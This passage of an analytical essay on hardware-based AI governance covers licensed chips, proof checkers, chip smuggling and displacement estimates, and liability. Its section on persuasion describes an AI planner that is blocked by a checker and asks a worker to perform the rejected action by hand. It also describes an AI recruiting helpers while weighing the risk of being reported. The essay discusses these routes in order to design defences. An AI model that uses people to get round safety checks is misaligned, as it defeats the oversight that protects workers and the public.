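The strongest fear about all these schemes is that, if they work, whoever controls them could abuse them. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a regulator could shut down every AI system that depends on metered licences by no longer issuing them. A government could use the same power to shut down a newspaper's AI systems or ruin a competitor of a company it favours.

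Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse", but argue that requiring several major states to approve each rule would make it hard for one of them to pursue its own political aims. For licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of a group of states could be enough. In a group of five, all five would have to refuse before a chip stopped. That protects a company from a hostile government but lets any one of the five keep a dangerous project running.

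An open design supports these limits by letting outsiders look for a hidden eighth key that would override the other seven. The limits also apply to regulators. A regulator with one of the seven keys can't change a rule alone, and a public log would show what it had signed.

Shared keys protect states from each other better than they protect people from their own governments, because several governments might agree on a rule against models that help dissidents. Aarne and Petrie would therefore put enforcement only in specialised AI chips, not in personal devices, and would write limits on its use into national laws or constitutions. A later government could repeal those limits, and the hardware would already be in place.

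They also argue that governments convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons will impose some kind of control anyway, and that FlexHEG could make that control more private and more open to scrutiny. This is plausible for a government that has already decided to act, but a working switch also makes control easier for governments with weaker reasons to impose it.

Chips that only report would give governments less power, since an owner could refuse an unlawful request and keep computing, though she might face penalties. Another safeguard is a baseline, a set of computations that a chip always allows, even when its licence or rules have expired. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline might cover any work on a small enough group of chips, and particular models that the authorities have irrevocably approved. But nobody could force owners to accept a correction to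 the baseline. A model would stay approved even if it turned out to be dangerous, and better algorithms might one day make even small groups of chips dangerous.

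## Dealing with devices and people outside the system

A proof checker constrains only the commands that reach it, so whoever holds the keys to proof-gated devices controls only those devices. If the warehouse vehicle's checker rejects a command of 2.5 metres per second, somebody can use an older vehicle without a checker, buy one from a manufacturer that doesn't fit checkers, or drive a forklift. This is a problem even if all the mathematics is correct. It is more serious for motors than for AI chips, because motors have much better substitutes.

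### Chips already in use

Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in enforcement would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier development, the work of building the most capable models. The estimate is the sum of two parts:

- 1 to 4 years to add the enforcement to all leading chip designs
- 2.7 to 3.9 years, once the new chips are on sale, until the old ones are no longer useful for frontier development

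The first part is a rough guess, and Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. The count begins when manufacturers start work, so if they started in January 2027, the old chips would stay useful until some time between September 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready by 2027 because companies planned enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might train later models in them.

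Old chips lose importance even if they keep working, because companies buy so many new ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. The total roughly tripled that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total will eventually grow at the same rate.

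If the total grows by a factor of *g* each year and every new chip has enforcement, the old chips' share after *t* years is 1/*gᵗ*, assuming nobody retires any.

| Yearly growth of the total | Old chips' share after 2.7 years | Old chips' share after 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5% | 1.4% |
| 2.5-fold | 8% | 3% |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 21% |

At recent growth rates, the second part of the estimate looks reasonable. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that displacement would take longer if growth slowed. Growth may well slow, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading developers may be using most of the world's AI chips. After that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year for those developers to keep quadrupling their computing power.

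The table also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. Nvidia's chips account for just over 60% of the total, according to Epoch AI, so a rule that covered only Nvidia would leave out almost 40%. Every chip sold during the design stage also lacks enforcement. If the total keeps tripling each year, each extra year of design triples the number of uncontrolled chips.

### What old chips can still do

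A new chip design can take over sales quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips largely displaced the H100 and H200 in the company's sales during 2025. But many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

More efficient algorithms make these chips more useful every year. Suppose a model that could do a particular harm takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better algorithms halve that number each year (both figures are illustrative). At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to train it. Four years later, the same chips would need 18 days. They make up 0.05% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

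According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level. Part of that drop probably comes from cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers rather than better algorithms.

The displacement estimate is therefore more useful for some dangers than for others. In a race between leading developers, a company with only old chips falls behind because its rivals have so many new ones. If the danger is a model with a fixed level of ability, the risk depends on the number of old chips, which doesn't fall when their share does.

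Petrie and Aarne propose controlling chips that people already own, either by adding guarantee processors to existing servers or by updating the chips' firmware to require licences. Both would be faster than designing a new chip. But an owner can separate an added processor from the chip more easily than a built-in one, and the firmware would have only the chip's existing, limited protection.

Five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so an agreement with them would reach most of it. The other 29% is equivalent to almost 6 million H100s, and Epoch AI doesn't have a full breakdown of who owns the chips it can't assign to large, known owners. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing power in September 2026, at 86 sites, so inspectors with the same information would still have to find more than half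 of the total.

### Manufacturing new devices without checkers

A rule that every new device must have a checker is easiest to enforce when few firms can make the device. Advanced AI chips come close to meeting this condition, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Besides a processor factory, a new supplier would need high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, which Epoch AI found were the bottlenecks in 2025.

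China is making the largest effort to build an independent supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold 112,500 of its Ascend AI chips in the third quarter of 2024, with the combined computing power of about 45,000 H100s. Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100s and H200s in the same quarter. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

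About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. These shares rely partly on customs records, which may miss smuggled chips. A tenth of the total at the end of 2025 would be equivalent to 2 million H100s. Epoch AI calculates that a company with 1 million could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. China's supply is small by frontier standards but large enough to matter for any danger that training runs of that size could create.

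Estimates of smuggling are uncertain. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case involving a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some under false labels. That is about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each, a typical H100 price. Such cases confirm large-scale smuggling, but they can't show how much of it succeeds.

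A checker built into a chip would remain there if the chip were smuggled, so smuggling weakens it less than it weakens location rules, such as those in the proposed Chip Security Act. But smuggling still gives someone a chip that no inspector knows about and unlimited time to open it.

Motors are at the other extreme. Many firms and hobbyists can make a simple motor controller from a cheap processor and a few power transistors. The warehouse can require proof-gated vehicles in its own building, but no government could realistically stop people from building a vehicle without a checker.

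Laboratory equipment falls between the two. A machine that synthesises DNA needs precise fluid handling and special chemicals, so fewer firms make it, but none of them is as hard to replace as ASML. Machines sold before the rule took effect would also keep working. A regulator might do better to control something scarcer than the machine, such as the chemicals or the companies that make DNA to order.

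### Persuading people to do it by hand

When the checker stops the vehicle from moving a pallet, the vehicle's AI planner could message a worker asking her to move it by forklift. She may not realise that the checker has just rejected the same action, much as Bybit's signers didn't know what they were approving. People also bypass safety devices for convenience, even when no AI asks them to.

The best measurements of how well AI persuades people come from milder requests. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations with an AI or a human, without telling them which. In three of the four experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy question, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement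 by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. They had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000, but AI raised agreement by 4.6 points more than they did.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

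The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants would give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7. So AI can persuade people to act, and not just to agree. But the request was legal, kind and cheap, and the participants had signed up for a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that results may differ when the stakes are higher, for people who wouldn't choose to take part, and for persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

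The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. A plot that needs a loyal helper for a year would therefore be harder to sustain than the initial effects suggest, but fading would matter little if the helper acted the same day.

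An AI might need to recruit only one helper among thousands of people, so the average effect is also the wrong measure for recruitment. No study of this size could rule out that one helper, because even if researchers asked all 6,923 people to do something dangerous and every one refused, the true rate of agreement could still be as high as one in 2,300 (at 95% confidence).

But an AI that asks many people for help risks being reported. If one person in 100,000 would agree and one in 100 would report the request, the AI can expect about 1,000 reports for each helper it finds. This protection is weaker when the request looks harmless, because nobody has a reason to report it.

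The builder can also treat messages as actions. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, an agent's messages go through the Airlock just as its payments do, so the contract could limit the planner to fixed notices such as "vehicle stopped in aisle 4". This limit wouldn't apply to another AI running elsewhere. For the most dangerous equipment, the site can require two people to approve each use and put a checker on the machine the helper would need.

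### Competing with unverified systems

A warehouse that waits for proofs may lose customers to one that doesn't. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but calls it "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI, because he doubts ordinary programs will beat machine learning at what it does best. He also argues that developers can't keep AI as a mere tool, because somebody will ask it for the best next action, feed the answer to a robot and repeat.

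His first point is a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to rewrite neural networks as proof-carrying code. It matters less for a device that checks each action, since the planner can remain a neural network. His second point is a reason to put the check on the robot, where it applies whether a person or a program in a loop sends the command. The remaining drawbacks are the cost of the hardware, the wait for proofs and the safe commands that the checker refuses. Benefits will offset some of these drawbacks, as when a proof lets an empty vehicle drive faster, but much will not be offset.

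If a government makes checkers compulsory, domestic companies all bear the same cost, and none can gain an advantage by leaving checkers out without breaking the law. Foreign companies and armed forces may still be exempt, so a mandate for AI chips would need an agreement between the main producing countries.

Liability makes owners pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a vehicle without a checker has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs 2 million euros, and a checker cuts this to 0.1%. The expected harm falls by 18,000 euros a year, so a checker that costs 5,000 euros a year is worth buying if the warehouse has to pay for all the harm. If victims typically recover only a fifth of their losses, the warehouse saves just 3,600 euros a year and has no financial reason to buy it. Victims of a catastrophe may recover a far smaller share, because a company worth 1 billion euros that causes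 1 trillion euros of harm can pay at most 0.1% of it.

Compulsory insurance helps when an accident costs more than the owner has. A discount for remote attestation, like the one from the warehouse's insurer, also rewards the owner before anything goes wrong. But insurers set prices from past losses and cap what they pay. They have no past losses for a catastrophe that has never happened, and it could cost more than any insurer has.

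Regulators could also start by requiring checkers only on a few very dangerous kinds of machines, such as certain laboratory machines or large groups of AI chips. This would affect far fewer buyers than requiring a checker on every motor, which would impose costs on every factory. For these buyers, a small extra cost matters less than being allowed to operate at all.

### The chokepoint test

Tegmark and Omohundro's imagined terrorists fail if a single check on their route holds. But the terrorists choose the route. Gating prevents a harm only if every practical route to it includes at least one step that

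- only gated devices can perform, and
- the rule can distinguish from legitimate work.

To apply the test, a regulator would list the routes and look for old devices, new devices without checkers, and people that could serve as substitutes at each gated step.

| Harm | Step to gate | Substitutes | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle hits a worker by accident | The speed command | Older vehicles and forklifts | High for each vehicle that has a checker |
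| Somebody deliberately runs over a worker | The speed command | Any vehicle without a checker | Low |
| A company secretly trains a frontier model | Large-scale computing | Old or smuggled chips | High once these are scarce compared with what the training needs |
| A thief runs a copy of an existing model | Computing on a few chips | Millions of old chips | Low for many years |
| Somebody makes a listed pathogen | DNA synthesis | Older machines and other laboratory methods | Depends on how much skill the substitutes take |

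Gating most devices protects against accidents more than against deliberate harm. If nine of the warehouse's ten vehicles have checkers, and all ten are used equally, the checkers could prevent up to 90% of the accidents caused by unsafe speed commands. But someone who wants to hurt a worker can use the tenth vehicle, so the checkers barely hinder them.

Whether someone could secretly train a dangerous model on old chips depends on how much computing power those chips hold. If they hold 5% of the total, a training run that would take 30 days on all the world's AI chips would take 600 days on the old ones, even if one organisation controlled them all. A smaller run would finish much sooner, so the regulator must estimate how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and lower that estimate as algorithms improve.
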